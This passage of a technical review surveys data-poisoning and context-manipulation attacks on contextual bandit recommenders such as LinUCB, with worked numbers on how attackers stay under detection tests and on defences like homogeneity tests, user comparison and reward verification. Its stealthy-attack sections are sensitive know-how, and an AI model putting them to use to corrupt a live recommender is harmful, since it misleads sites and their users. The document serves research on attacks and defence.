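Multiplying the context by α does not stop LinUCB from choosing the unwanted arm in the current round. The predicted reward and the uncertainty bonus are both proportional to the context's length, so every arm's score grows by the same factor. The attack works in later rounds, because the learner has stored an ordinary reward with a very long context. Regression on such records gives coefficients close to θₐ/α instead of θₐ. The arm's uncertainty bonus also shrinks by about the same factor, which makes LinUCB even less likely to choose the arm again.

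To choose α, the attacker needs a lower bound ν on the target's expected reward, and it sets α = 2/ν. If ν = 0.1, it multiplies the vector by 20. An unwanted article with a true click rate of 60% then appears to have a rate of 3%, below the target's minimum of 10%. Expected rewards never exceed 1, so no unwanted arm can appear to have an expected reward above 1/α = 0.05. Garcelon and colleagues think an advertiser could estimate ν from earlier campaigns, especially as it can pick an advertisement that does reasonably well with everyone.

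The other requirements are stricter. The proof covers only LinUCB, and the attacker must know the learner's internal state well enough to predict each choice. If it stretched the context in a round where the learner picked the target, it would make the target look worse to the learner. The true contexts must also be short, because a vector stretched twentyfold stays within the learner's maximum length L only if it was originally no longer than L/20. For longer contexts the attacker can stretch as far as L allows, but the guarantee no longer applies. Under these conditions the total size of the changes grows only as the cube of log T, although each change is large. With α = 20, it is nineteen times the length of the true context.

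Separate coefficients for each arm matter here too, because if all arms shared one θ, the stretched records could lower the prediction for the target along with the others.

### A million simulated rounds

Garcelon and colleagues tried both attacks on three simulated problems, each lasting a million rounds. The first was synthetic, with ten arms, ten possible contexts and 30 features. The second used ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 users of Jester, a joke recommender, and the third used ratings of 3,794 films by 162,539 users of MovieLens. For the last two, the researchers derived feature vectors from the ratings but generated rewards from a linear model with a little noise, so these problems also satisfied the linear assumption.

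Besides LinUCB, they attacked two learners that randomise. Linear Thompson sampling draws a random set of plausible coefficients for each arm and picks the arm with the highest predicted reward under those coefficients. ε-greedy usually picks the arm with the highest estimated reward, but occasionally one at random. The table gives the share of rounds in which each learner chose a target arm while under attack.

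| Learner | Data | Reward attack (one target arm) | Context attack (30% of arms are targets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | synthetic | 99.56% | 98.55% |
| LinUCB | Jester | 86.21% | 98.36% |
| LinUCB | MovieLens | 93.15% | 99.61% |
| ε-greedy | synthetic | 99.98% | 89.71% |
| ε-greedy | Jester | 99.96% | 99.85% |
| ε-greedy | MovieLens | 99.93% | 99.92% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | synthetic | 97.79% | 30.93% |
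| Linear Thompson sampling | Jester | 78.47% | 97.26% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | MovieLens | 84.55% | 98.82% |

Garcelon and colleagues did not run the two attacks on the same task, so comparing the rows does not show which attack is stronger. On Jester, the reward attacker had to promote a single joke to everyone, while the context attacker succeeded if the learner chose any of twelve. Without an attack, these learners chose the single target in at most 11% of rounds, but some member of the larger target set in 26–33%.

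The differences down the last column are more informative. On synthetic data, the context attack barely changed how often linear Thompson sampling chose target arms, which was 27.2% of the time without the attack. The total attack cost also grew in proportion to T. Garcelon and colleagues suspect that the learner's random draws sometimes led it to choose a target arm when the attacker had stretched the context, which corrupted the data on that arm. But randomness did not protect the same algorithm on Jester or MovieLens, and it gave ε-greedy little protection on any dataset. The theory does not explain why these results differ.

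The reward attack in the table always cuts the rewards of non-target arms to an average of zero. Garcelon and colleagues also tested a gentler version, which lowers a reward only enough to make the arm look worse than the target. They could not prove that it works against every learner, because the falsified rewards change over time. In the simulations, the gentler version did better on the real ratings. On Jester, linear Thompson sampling chose the target in 97.7% of rounds, compared with 78.5% under the attack in the table.

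### Why some linear problems resist reward attacks

With a shared θ, the attacker can no longer corrupt one arm's rewards without affecting the learner's estimates for the others, because the true contexts link the arms' rewards. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, found that some arms are then impossible to promote with little corruption, even when the learner is LinUCB with no defences.

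Their example has three arms with fixed contexts and θ = (1, 1):

| Arm | Context | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (target) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| B | (1, 2) | 3 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 1 |

Suppose an attacker with a sublinear budget got LinUCB to choose A in almost every round. Nearly all of A's rewards would then be genuine, so the learner would estimate the second coefficient as about 1, and the attacker would control only the first, a. The predicted rewards would be about 1 for A, 2 + a for B and 2 − a for C. The predictions for B and C add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, which is higher than the prediction for A. The learner would therefore stop choosing A, which contradicts the assumption.

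To make A look best, the attacker would have to push the second coefficient below zero. That means lowering A's reward by more than 1 in almost every round, so the total corruption would be proportional to T. Without C, the attacker could imitate a world with θ′ = (−2, 1), in which A still gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, and would have to falsify rewards only in the rare rounds when the learner tried B.

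The general test follows the same logic. Write x† for the target's context. The attacker looks for a false parameter θ′ that makes the margin ε as large as possible, subject to

x†ᵀθ′ = x†ᵀθ

xₐᵀθ′ + ε ≤ x†ᵀθ for every other arm a

‖θ′‖ ≤ 1

The first condition keeps the target's reward unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to corrupt any rewards once the learner has settled on the target. The second makes every other arm worse by at least ε. The third keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the true ones. If the largest possible ε is positive, an attacker who knows θ can steer any no-regret algorithm with sublinear total corruption. If it is zero or negative, Wang and colleagues prove that a suitably regularised LinUCB withstands every reward attack with sublinear total corruption.

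An attacker who doesn't know θ can still succeed when the test is positive. The attacker first fakes rewards that make the target look best, observes the target's genuine rewards while the learner keeps choosing it, and then computes θ′. Against LinUCB, the attack changes rewards by a total of about T^(3/4), or 32,000 units in a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate corrupted rewards, the total is about T^(4/5), or 63,000.

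This resistance stops an attacker from promoting a particular arm, but it may not protect the learner. In the example, an attacker can promote C with little corruption by imitating θ′ = (−1, 0), which leaves C's reward at 1 and lowers A's and B's to 0 and −1. C is worth as much as A, so an attacker who only wants to do harm can do just as much by promoting C. The test also assumes a fixed list of arms with fixed contexts, whereas a news site constantly replaces its articles.

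Later work has extended the test beyond ordinary bandits. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) considered learners that choose several arms at once. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) generalised the test to problems where actions affect later states, and checked its predictions on three simulated control tasks. The attacker achieved its goal in 97–100% of cases where the test classified the task as vulnerable, and failed in 88–93% of cases where the test classified it as robust.

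A sublinear context attack also fails in the three-arm example, provided that the displayed vectors have limited length. Most of the learner's records would still be genuine, so it would still learn that the second coefficient is about 1 and prefer B or C whenever it saw the true contexts. The attacker could make the learner choose the target arm in individual rounds by altering the contexts it sees, but would have to do so again in every such round.

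### Controlling what one visitor sees

Garcelon and colleagues analyse an attacker of this kind, who has infected one person's device and wants the site to show them a target article. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the person's context that makes LinUCB pick the target, but sometimes no change, however large, is enough.

Suppose LinUCB has almost no uncertainty left, and two articles have the coefficients (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4). A target with coefficients (0.25, 0.25) is halfway between them, so for every context its predicted reward is the average of theirs. It can tie with them but never have the highest predicted reward on its own. A target with coefficients (0.3, 0.3) can. For a visitor whose true context is (1, 0), this target overtakes the first article once the displayed context passes (0.8, 0.4), a change of length 0.45.

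LinUCB keeps a set of plausible coefficients for each arm. In the general case, the attack is possible if and only if some of the target arm's plausible coefficients lie outside the convex hull of all the other arms' plausible coefficients, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them. Uncertainty about the target therefore helps the attacker. A new article's estimate may lie well inside the hull while its plausible set extends beyond it.

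In the experiments, the attacker tried to make LinUCB choose the worst arm for one user out of a hundred. LinUCB chose that arm on 88.30% of the user's visits with synthetic data and on more than 99.9% with Jester and MovieLens, compared with less than 0.4% without an attack. To achieve this, the attacker solved a slow optimisation problem at each visit. A faster approximation succeeded on 97.81% of visits with Jester but only 4.09% with MovieLens. Jester's arms are easier to promote this way because fewer of them have coefficients inside the convex hull of the others (5%, against 8% for MovieLens and 20% for the synthetic data). The total change to the contexts grew linearly in every case.

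*Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (2018) describes an attack that alters past rewards so that the learner picks the attacker's chosen arm in one particular context. The attacker needs access to the site's records, and the altered rewards can also change the recommendations for other visitors.

An attacker who controls only the visitor's device can often falsify the context more easily than the reward. Malware that edits cookies can probably fake a click as well. But if the reward is a purchase, Garcelon and colleagues point out that an attacker can't easily alter it just by controlling the device. The shop has its own record of the order and the payment.

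### Are context attacks the hardest to carry out?

The claim that context attacks are the most difficult predates Telikani and Gandomi's paper. In *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2021) ranked three attacks on a learner whose data travel over a network. They considered reward attacks the easiest, because the attacker can set the reward to any value. They considered replacing the chosen action harder, because the attacker then gets whatever reward the substitute produces. They ranked context attacks hardest, for the same timing reason as Telikani and Gandomi. They did not test the ranking by comparing the three attacks.

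The proofs support Liu and Lai when the attacker can intercept everything. Garcelon and colleagues' reward attack works on any no-regret learner, but their context attack requires a predictable one. An attacker does not always need to know the learner's internals. Telikani and Gandomi tested an attacker who saw only contexts and choices against five learners, most of them based on neural networks, for 5,000 rounds on each of three real datasets. Against one robust neural learner, the attacker got the intended arm chosen about half the time (a ratio of 0.47–0.55, compared with 0.21–0.33 for the best earlier attack). A neural version of Thompson sampling consistently had lower regret than the standard deterministic learners.

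However, the ranking depends on the attacker's access. It reverses for malware on a shopper's computer when the reward is a purchase. The sellers studied by Kleine Buening and colleagues write the context themselves, so they do not have to intercept anything.

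## What evidence does a corrupted reward leave?

A reward attack leaves every context in the learner's records correct, but the learner sees only one noisy reward per round, for the arm it chose. It can rarely recognise a single false reward, because an erased click leaves the same record as a visitor who wasn't interested. To detect an attack, it has to compare rewards that should agree, starting with rewards from the same arm at different times.

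### An arm compared with its own past

Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, built a test on this comparison for bandits without contexts. If nobody interferes, all of an arm's rewards come from one distribution, and their average settles around one value. An attacker who lets some genuine rewards through and then starts lowering them breaks this pattern. The test has three steps:

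1. After each pull of an arm, the learner computes the arm's average reward so far.
2. It draws an interval around that average, extending a distance β(n, δ) to either side, where n is the number of pulls.
3. It keeps every interval it has drawn for the arm, and raises the alarm if they no longer have a point in common.

The half-width is

β(n, δ) = √((2σ²/n) · log(π²Nn²/(3δ)))

where N is the number of arms, σ measures the noise, and δ is the risk of a false alarm that the learner accepts. With honest rewards, the chance that an arm's average after n pulls is off by β or more is at most 6δ/(π²Nn²). The terms 1/n² add up to π²/6, so the total risk is at most δ/N for each arm and δ for all of them. Otherwise the true mean lies in every interval, and the intervals share at least that point. With δ = 0.05, the learner therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long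 it runs.

Suppose there are two arms, with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. One arm gives a reward of 0.8 on its first pull, and an attacker then changes all its later rewards to 0.3.

| Pulls | Average so far | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.312 | 0.488 to 1.112 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.180 | 0.220 to 0.580 |
| 11 | 0.345 | 0.133 | 0.213 to 0.478 |
| 100 | 0.305 | 0.053 | 0.252 to 0.358 |

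The eleventh interval is the first that does not overlap with the interval from the first pull, so the alarm comes after eleven pulls.

Clicks are much noisier. For a reward that can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the safe choice is σ = 0.5, which makes every interval five times as wide. If an article has a click rate of 5% and an attacker starts erasing all its clicks, its average reward can fall by at most 0.05. The test can detect this only if the interval's half-width was already below 0.05 when the attack began, which takes about 4,300 uncorrupted showings. Intervals designed for rare clicks would need fewer showings, but a news article may be out of date before the site has enough data.

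### What the test can rule out

A successful reward attack also reduces the evidence against it, because the learner stops choosing the arms whose rewards the attacker lowers. UCB, however, never abandons an arm completely. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* that, for large enough t, a standard version of UCB pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times in t rounds, whatever rewards it receives. In a million rounds that is 13 pulls, just enough for the alarm in the example.

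Wang, Wang and Wang ask whether an attacker can make UCB1, another standard version, choose a target arm in almost every round without being detected. The answer depends on the first reward from the first arm that the learner pulls. If this reward exceeds the target's true mean by more than β(1, δ), an attack whose total change to the rewards grows sublinearly cannot both succeed and stay undetected. To keep the intervals overlapping, the attacker would have to leave the first arm looking better than the target, so UCB1 would keep pulling the first arm.

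With the numbers above and a target whose true mean is 0.3, the first reward must exceed 0.612. If the first arm's true mean is 0.8 and the noise is normally distributed, it does so 97% of the time. In a long enough run, the test then detects an attack that almost always succeeds with a probability of about 97%. The guarantee drops to 45% if the first arm's true mean is 0.6, and to 13% if it is 0.5. Wang, Wang and Wang prove a similar result for ε-greedy when its rate of random exploration falls in proportion to 1/t.

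If the first reward is below the threshold, they show an attack that the test is unlikely to detect. The attacker leaves the first arm's first reward unchanged, then lowers the later ones as far as it can while keeping the arm's intervals overlapping. If the first reward was 0.5, the attacker can bring the long-run average down to about 0.19, well below the target's 0.3. For every other unwanted arm, the attacker chooses a reduction at the first pull and subtracts the same amount each time. This shifts all of the arm's intervals equally, so it does not affect whether they overlap. The total reduction in rewards grows only as log T. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected an earlier, cruder attack with high probability but did not detect the new one.

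The learner cannot avoid this by choosing a smaller δ. Setting δ = 0.001 makes false alarms very rare, but it also increases the first half-width from 0.31 to 0.42, so larger corruptions can go undetected.

Not every bandit algorithm has this protection. Wang, Wang and Wang construct learners that perform well on honest data, but an attacker can almost always steer them without detection, whatever the first reward was. The attacker exploits the unusual ways these learners choose arms, so the result does not imply that common randomised algorithms are equally vulnerable.

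### Attacks that are constant from the first round

Wang, Wang and Wang say that no one can control the first reward. That is reasonable in their model because rewards have no lower limit, so an attacker who doesn't yet know the target's reward can't be sure that a reduction in the first round will be large enough. Clicks, however, can't go below 0. Rangi and colleagues describe an attacker who, from the first round, reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner picks anything but the target. The average is then 0 after every pull, so the intervals all have the same centre and the alarm never sounds. Garcelon and colleagues' version, which replaces the reward with random noise that has a constant mean, also passes the test, apart from the usual small risk of an alarm.

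No comparison over time, however sensitive, can detect false rewards that always follow the same distribution, because the arm's history contains no change to find. This happens in the world of erased clicks, which the learner could not distinguish from an honest one. A site might still become suspicious if an article received no clicks in 10,000 showings, but the attacker can avoid this by leaving a few clicks in place, as long as the article still looks worse than the target.

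A shared θ can make a constant attack harder to carry out. Wang, Xu and Wang acknowledge that a homogeneity test could detect their attack on linear bandits, because an attacker who doesn't know θ switches from one false parameter to another partway through. To avoid switching, the attacker would need to start with a false parameter that works throughout, and the range of such parameters can be very narrow. Suppose a third arm with context (−0.9, 0) is added to their example, which has arms A = (0, 1) and B = (1, 2), with A as the target. If A's true reward is 1, the first false coefficient must be below −1 to make B look worse than A, and above −1.11 to make the third arm look worse than A. The attacker would have to guess A's reward to within about 5% before seeing any data.

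A shared θ also lets the learner compare different arms. In Wang, Xu and Wang's original example, where the third arm is C = (−1, 2), the expected rewards of B and C must add up to four times that of A. An attacker who always reports 0 for B and C and leaves A's reward at 1 passes the test on each arm separately but fails this one, because the rewards of B and C should add up to 4. The check needs more arms than features, since with only A and B, any two averages fit some θ. It also needs the linear model to be accurate. Real click rates are only roughly linear, so the site has to tolerate some disagreement, which an attacker can exploit.

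### When the same situation never recurs

On a news site with detailed visitor profiles, the same context may never occur twice. An article's average click rate then depends on who visits, so it can change even if the rewards are uncorrupted and θ is constant. The learner therefore has to test the residuals, which are the differences between each reward and the prediction for its context.

Wu, Iyer and Wang (2018), in *Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment*, developed such a test for LinUCB. It counts a prediction as a miss if the residual is larger than the learner's uncertainty bonus plus an allowance for noise. While θ stays the same, the probability of a miss is at most δ₁. The learner discards its model if the share of misses in the last τ rounds exceeds

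δ₁ + √(ln(1/δ₂)/(2τ))

where δ₂ limits the risk of a false alarm at each check. With both values at 0.05 and a window of 200 rounds, the limit is 13.7%, or 27 misses. In a simulation of 5,000 rounds, in which θ changed abruptly every 800, the test noticed the changes almost at once. The learner's regret was about 66, compared with 386 for ordinary LinUCB.

Those changes were large, however. Most or all of the arms' expected rewards moved by more than 0.9. The proof covers only changes above 2√λ + 2ε, where λ is the ridge penalty and ε is the allowance for noise. With the simulation's settings and δ₁ = 0.05, this comes to 0.83, almost the whole range of a click probability. (In further simulations with smaller changes, regret stayed low, partly because an outdated model does less harm when little has changed.)

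The test also needs more time if only some arms have changed. With both risks again at 0.05, Wu and colleagues' formula gives a minimum window of 10 rounds if every arm has changed, but about 380 if one in five has. If fewer than about one in twenty have changed, the misses they cause can be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones, and the proof no longer guarantees detection. An attacker who falsifies the rewards of only a few arms is likewise harder to detect.

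The attacker can also choose contexts where the learner tolerates large errors. In the earlier example with one rare record among a hundred, a false reward did fifty times as much damage in the rare record as in a common one. The uncertainty bonus is also about seven times as wide for the rare record, so the test is least sensitive where a false reward does the most damage.

### Is it an attack or an honest change?

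Wu and colleagues designed their test to detect changes in what readers want, not attacks. Such changes are common. In their records of more than 45 million visits to Yahoo's front page over ten days, one article's click rate fell after the article first appeared, rose over the next two days and then fell again. An attacker who gradually erased clicks could have produced the same pattern.

*Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (2026) distinguishes corruption from honest drift by whether the true means change. Corruption alters the observations while the true means stay fixed, whereas honest drift changes the means, and they stay changed. The learner sees only the observations, but the right response depends on which case applies. If the means have drifted, the old records are out of date and the learner should start again from new ones, but if an attack has begun,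 the old records are the reliable ones.

Wang, Wang and Wang mention restarting the estimates as one possible response to an alarm, but leave the question open. If an attacker left the early rewards intact and corrupted only later ones, a restart would discard the honest data, and the learner would go on collecting false data. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses the opposite response for a model that learns a series of tasks. When its detector finds an attack, the learner discards the suspect update and returns to the previous version of the model, so only attacks small enough to escape detection have a lasting effect. But if the detector mistakes a real change in what users want for an attack, the learner discards that change too.

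Better change detection helps with only the first half of this problem. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) combines a change detector with an ordinary bandit algorithm and forces the learner to explore at regular intervals. If the detector works as intended, regret comes from the forced exploration, the delay before the learner notices a change, and the ordinary learning between changes. Forced exploration should also help against a reward attack that starts late, because it provides new data on arms that the attacker has made unattractive. But the learner can find out why the rewards changed only from a source of information that the attacker does not control.

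### Comparing users with one another

If only some users are malicious, the others can provide that information. Comparing users is statistically similar to looking for changes over time. *Unifying Clustered and Non-stationary Bandits* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2020) uses the same homogeneity test to detect changes and to group similar users.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization*, apply the idea to malicious users who behave normally most of the time and occasionally falsify their rewards. They assume that users fall into clusters whose members have the same tastes. The learner estimates each cluster's θ by a weighted regression that gives less influence to uncertain records, and each user's own θ by ordinary ridge regression. It flags a user if the two estimates differ by more than their combined uncertainty plus an allowance for corruption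 within the cluster. Once the learner has identified the clusters correctly, a flagged user is malicious with probability at least 1 − 5δ. The theorem does not limit how many malicious users the learner misses.

Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the method with simulated attacks in runs of a million rounds. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious user as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method reached 0.855 on synthetic data, 0.85 on MovieLens and 0.84 on Amazon reviews, but only 0.628 on Yelp. The attackers falsified rewards only in the first 20,000 rounds. On the synthetic data, that was about 20 rounds per user, and the AUC was still only 0.599 after 200,000 rounds. The later improvement probably came from honest data collected after the attack, which helped the learner identify the clusters more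 accurately.

Yelp also had the largest share of malicious users, 31% compared with 10% on MovieLens and 3.5% on Amazon. That may explain part of the difference, since comparing users with their peers is less useful when more of those peers are malicious. Attackers who all imitate the same false tastes from the beginning could be even harder to find, because they would look like an ordinary cluster. Zeng and colleagues, whose attackers register fake accounts, leave anomaly detection and audits of individual arms to future work.

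A learner can also limit the influence of malicious users without identifying them. In *Coordinated Attacks against Contextual Bandits*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022) assume that all honest users have the same preferences, while a fraction α of users may coordinate and report anything, including false contexts. In the simplest version, with one context, the learner randomly assigns each user to one arm and averages each user's rewards. It then discards the most extreme averages for each arm and takes the mean of the rest.

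Malicious users can avoid being discarded by keeping their averages near the edge of the normal range. After n interactions, an honest user's average typically differs from the truth by about 1/√n, and malicious users can all place theirs on the same side. The remaining error is about √(α/n), where α is the fraction of users who are malicious. To reduce it, the learner has to interact more often with each user, because recruiting more users does not help. For an error of 0.05 with 10% malicious users, it needs about 40 interactions per user, ignoring constants.

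Learning takes more interactions per user when there are many contexts and many arms. With 20 articles and at least as many kinds of context, Kwon and colleagues' algorithm needs about 800 interactions per user for the same accuracy, again ignoring constants and logarithms. They prove that any algorithm needs at least about 80 unless the number of users is extremely large. If everyone were honest, a site with enough users could pool their data, and the number of interactions needed per user would not grow with the number of articles or contexts.

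### Verifying a small number of rewards

Comparing users does not help if the attacker sits between the site and all of them. The site then needs a second source for at least some rewards, such as a payment record or a separate log of clicks. Even a few checks can reveal a constant attack. In the earlier example, 60% of visitors click and the attacker erases half of those clicks, so 30% of the records are false. Ten random checks would have a 97% chance of finding at least one false record.

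The chance of finding a false record depends on which records the site checks. Suppose the attacker erases clicks on every article except the target, and the learner already shows the target in 96% of rounds. If the other articles have a true click rate of 10%, only 0.4% of all records are false. Fifty checks spread over the whole log would have an 18% chance of finding a false record, while fifty checks limited to the other articles would have a more than 99% chance.

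Rangi and colleagues study how many checks a learner needs to choose well, not just to notice the attack. Their learner has no contexts but can check the true reward in any round. In their simplest method, the learner checks every reward until it is confident which arm is best, then chooses that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards. This works even if an attacker controls every unchecked reward. The method needs roughly log T/Δ² checks for each inferior arm, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the difference between that arm's expected reward and the best arm's. In a million rounds, ignoring constants, it takes about 1,400 checks to distinguish a 40% click rate from 30%, and about 35,000 to distinguish 40% from 38%. They prove that the number of checks must grow at least in proportion to log T if the regret is to stay as low as it would be without an attack.

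A fixed limit on the number of checks is a bigger problem. If the learner can make only B checks across K arms, it can't reliably detect differences smaller than about √(K/B). An attacker with no budget limit can make the learner lose that much in every round. With ten arms and 1,000 checks, the loss is about 0.1 clicks per round, or 100,000 clicks in a million rounds.

The learner does better if the attacker also has a limited budget C and must decide on each change before seeing which arm the learner picks. Rangi and colleagues' algorithm for this case lets unverified rewards influence an arm's estimate, but keeps the estimate within a margin around the average of its verified rewards. The extra regret is then roughly the smaller of C and T/√B, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of arms. The result extends to an attacker who sees the chosen arm first, but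 only if the learner knows C in advance.

These results do not cover contexts. In a linear contextual bandit, a verified reward gives information mainly about similar contexts, so the site would have to spread its checks over all the kinds of visitors and articles that matter.

A defender who can't obtain true rewards can sometimes plant cases with a known answer. *Bait* (2026) does this while training an AI agent on rewards that come from a user's environment and may encourage harmful behaviour. The defender adds prepared responses to each group that the environment scores. An acceptable reward function should score these below the other responses. If the prepared responses' average reward is at least as high as that of the others, the defender concludes that the reward function is harmful and penalises learning from that group. This can work even if the rewards were wrong from the first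 round, because the defender compares them with a ranking it already knows.

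## What evidence does a corrupted context leave?

A context attacker leaves the recorded rewards accurate, so the site's count of clicks stays correct. If the attack makes the learner show worse articles, the count falls by the full number of clicks lost. Only the description of the visitor or the article is false. The site can compare that description with the contexts it has seen before, with the reward that follows, and with the other contexts in the same sequence.

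Most work on the last of these comparisons concerns agents whose actions affect what they see next, such as robots. *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* (Franzmeyer, Henriques et al., 2022) argues that the usual attacks on such agents are easy to detect, and that a careful attacker would show the agent a false but coherent world. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer et al., 2024) turns this idea into an exact definition of detectability.

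### Comparing contexts with past ones

The simplest check measures the range and length of the displayed vector, and it works well against the stretching attack of Garcelon and colleagues. Their guarantee requires honest contexts to be far shorter than the learner's maximum length L, so a site with records of a few hundred honest visitors would notice that the first stretched vectors were unusually long. If honest contexts are longer, the attacker must shorten the stretched vector to length L. Garcelon and colleagues concede that the attack may then be easy to detect, since it works by breaking an assumption of the learner.

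Detecting milder attacks requires comparing whole distributions. Suppose 80% of a site's visitors follow sport and 20% follow finance, and an attacker swaps the two labels for a random tenth of visitors. The displayed share of sport readers drops to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. A test needs about 410 visitors to have a 90% chance of detecting this change with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The attacker can avoid detection by swapping the labels of equal numbers of visitors from each group, for example 5% of all visitors in each direction, which keeps the displayed shares at 80% and 20%.

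Both checks need a clean reference sample. If the attack began on the day the site launched, the site's reference sample will include false contexts.

They also get weaker as the number of features grows, because the reference sample covers less and less of the space. With 24 yes-or-no features there are almost 17 million possible profiles, and many honest visitors will have one that the site has never recorded. For continuous features, Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a standard rate for estimating a probability density, by which the error shrinks only as N^(−4/(4+d)) for N records and d dimensions. With one feature, a site can halve the error by collecting 2.4 times as much data. With 24 features it needs 128 times as much. (An attacker who wants to confirm that its contexts look normal has the same difficulty.)

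In high dimension, a vector's length also does little to reveal corruption. Suppose every feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a single feature, a false value of 6 is easy to spot because it is six standard deviations from the average. With a thousand independent features, uncorrupted vectors have a length of about 31.6, give or take 0.7. A change of length 6 in a direction unrelated to the visitor's profile raises this to about 32.2, which is within the normal range. But if the change points along θ, it moves the predicted reward by 6‖θ‖.

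This suggests that a site with a good estimate of θ could do better by monitoring the distribution of its predictions, which are only one number per article, and ignoring the directions of the feature space that don't affect them. This check would again expose an attacker who pushed a prediction six standard deviations from the average, but not one who only made a sport reader look like a typical finance reader.

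### Two visitor types and a 10% swap

Checking contexts against rewards can reveal some attacks that leave the contexts looking normal. Suppose sport readers and finance readers are equally common, and a visitor clicks the right article 90% of the time and the wrong one 40% of the time. An attacker swaps the sport and finance labels in a random 10% of rounds.

The displayed mix is still 50/50, and each displayed label is one that the site sees all the time. No test on the contexts alone can find this attack, however many visitors arrive. The learner, meanwhile, shows each visitor the article that appears to be right. In 90% of rounds it really is right, and in the other 10% it is wrong, so the average reward becomes

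0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85

instead of 0.9. The usual formula gives the number of rounds that a test needs to tell these two rates apart, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and 90% power:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05)² ≈ 362

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the points that cut off 5% and 10% of a normal distribution. The same formula gives the cost of slower and faster attacks:

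| Share of rounds swapped | Average reward | Rounds needed | Clicks lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 20 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 362 | 18 |
| 5% | 0.875 | 1,350 | 34 |
| 1% | 0.895 | 31,400 | 157 |

An attacker who strikes less often does more harm before being detected, because halving the attack rate roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed to detect it. Over a million rounds, the total number of clicks varies by about 300 through chance. The attacker could swap roughly 1,750 visitors, removing about 880 clicks, before this test had a 90% chance of detecting the attack. In general, the number of swaps needed for detection grows as √T, so ordinary noise hides an attacker whose number of swaps grows more slowly than that.

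The calculation assumes the 90% is known. If the site has to estimate it from an earlier clean period, it needs about 750 rounds from that period and another 750 from the suspect period. If the swaps began at launch, the average is 85% throughout, and the homogeneity test detects no change.

An alarm also doesn't show which part of the site's data is false. On the rare occasions when the learner shows the apparently wrong article, visitors click 45% of the time instead of 40%, because one in ten actually wanted it. A reward attacker who leaves the contexts correct can reproduce both click rates by erasing one in eighteen clicks on the right articles and adding a click for one in twelve of the visitors who ignored a wrong one. As with the three indistinguishable worlds, the site would need an independent record of the visitors or the clicks to know which attack it faces.

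### Comparing contexts with one another

On a news site, one visitor usually has nothing to do with the next, so the order of the contexts contains little information unless a visitor returns. A returning visitor's year of birth should not change, and the number of articles they have ever read cannot go down. The site can use these facts to detect corruption only if it can recognise the visitor and knows which changes are possible.

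A robot can learn much more from the comparison, because each observation should follow from the last one and the action it took in between. Attacks on such agents traditionally keep each change as small as possible, a goal researchers took from image recognition, where people can't see small changes. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that small changes made independently at every step do not produce a possible sequence. If a robot in a grid of cells turns left and the next image shows it facing right, the image is false, even if it looks ordinary by itself. An agent with a model of its environment can calculate how probable the displayed sequence is and raise an alarm when the probability is too low.

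Checking only consecutive pairs can miss corruption. *Illusory Attacks* (2022), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, gives an example of two processes with identical step-by-step transition probabilities. In one of them, the final state depends on which of two branches the process took several steps earlier, so only the whole history distinguishes the two.

The agent may also have a sensor that the attacker can't manipulate. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe a rescue robot whose attacker can manipulate its cameras but not its internal accelerometers. They call such a source "realism feedback". For a news site, the equivalent is its own log of what a visitor has read, which malware on the visitor's device can't edit.

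### When is a context attack undetectable?

Each of the three comparisons uses only part of the victim's history, which is everything it observed and did. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack perfectly illusory if the history has the same probability distribution with the attack as without it. No test of the history can then detect the attack better than chance, regardless of the statistic or computing power it uses.

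For attacks that are only nearly hidden, they measure the difference between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) · log(P(h)/Q(h))

The sum runs over all possible histories h, P is their distribution without the attack, and Q is the distribution with it. The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as they move apart. It limits every possible detector. A test with false-alarm rate α and miss rate β can exist only if

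α log(α/(1−β)) + (1−α) log((1−α)/β) ≤ KL(P‖Q)

With α = 5% and β = 10%, the left side is 1.99 (in natural logarithms). In the two-type example, each round with an observed reward adds 0.0109 to the divergence, so any detector with these error rates needs at least 1.99/0.0109 ≈ 183 rounds. The test above needed 362, so a better test could reduce that number by at most half. If the site did not observe rewards, the divergence would be zero and the attack would be perfectly illusory at any swap rate.

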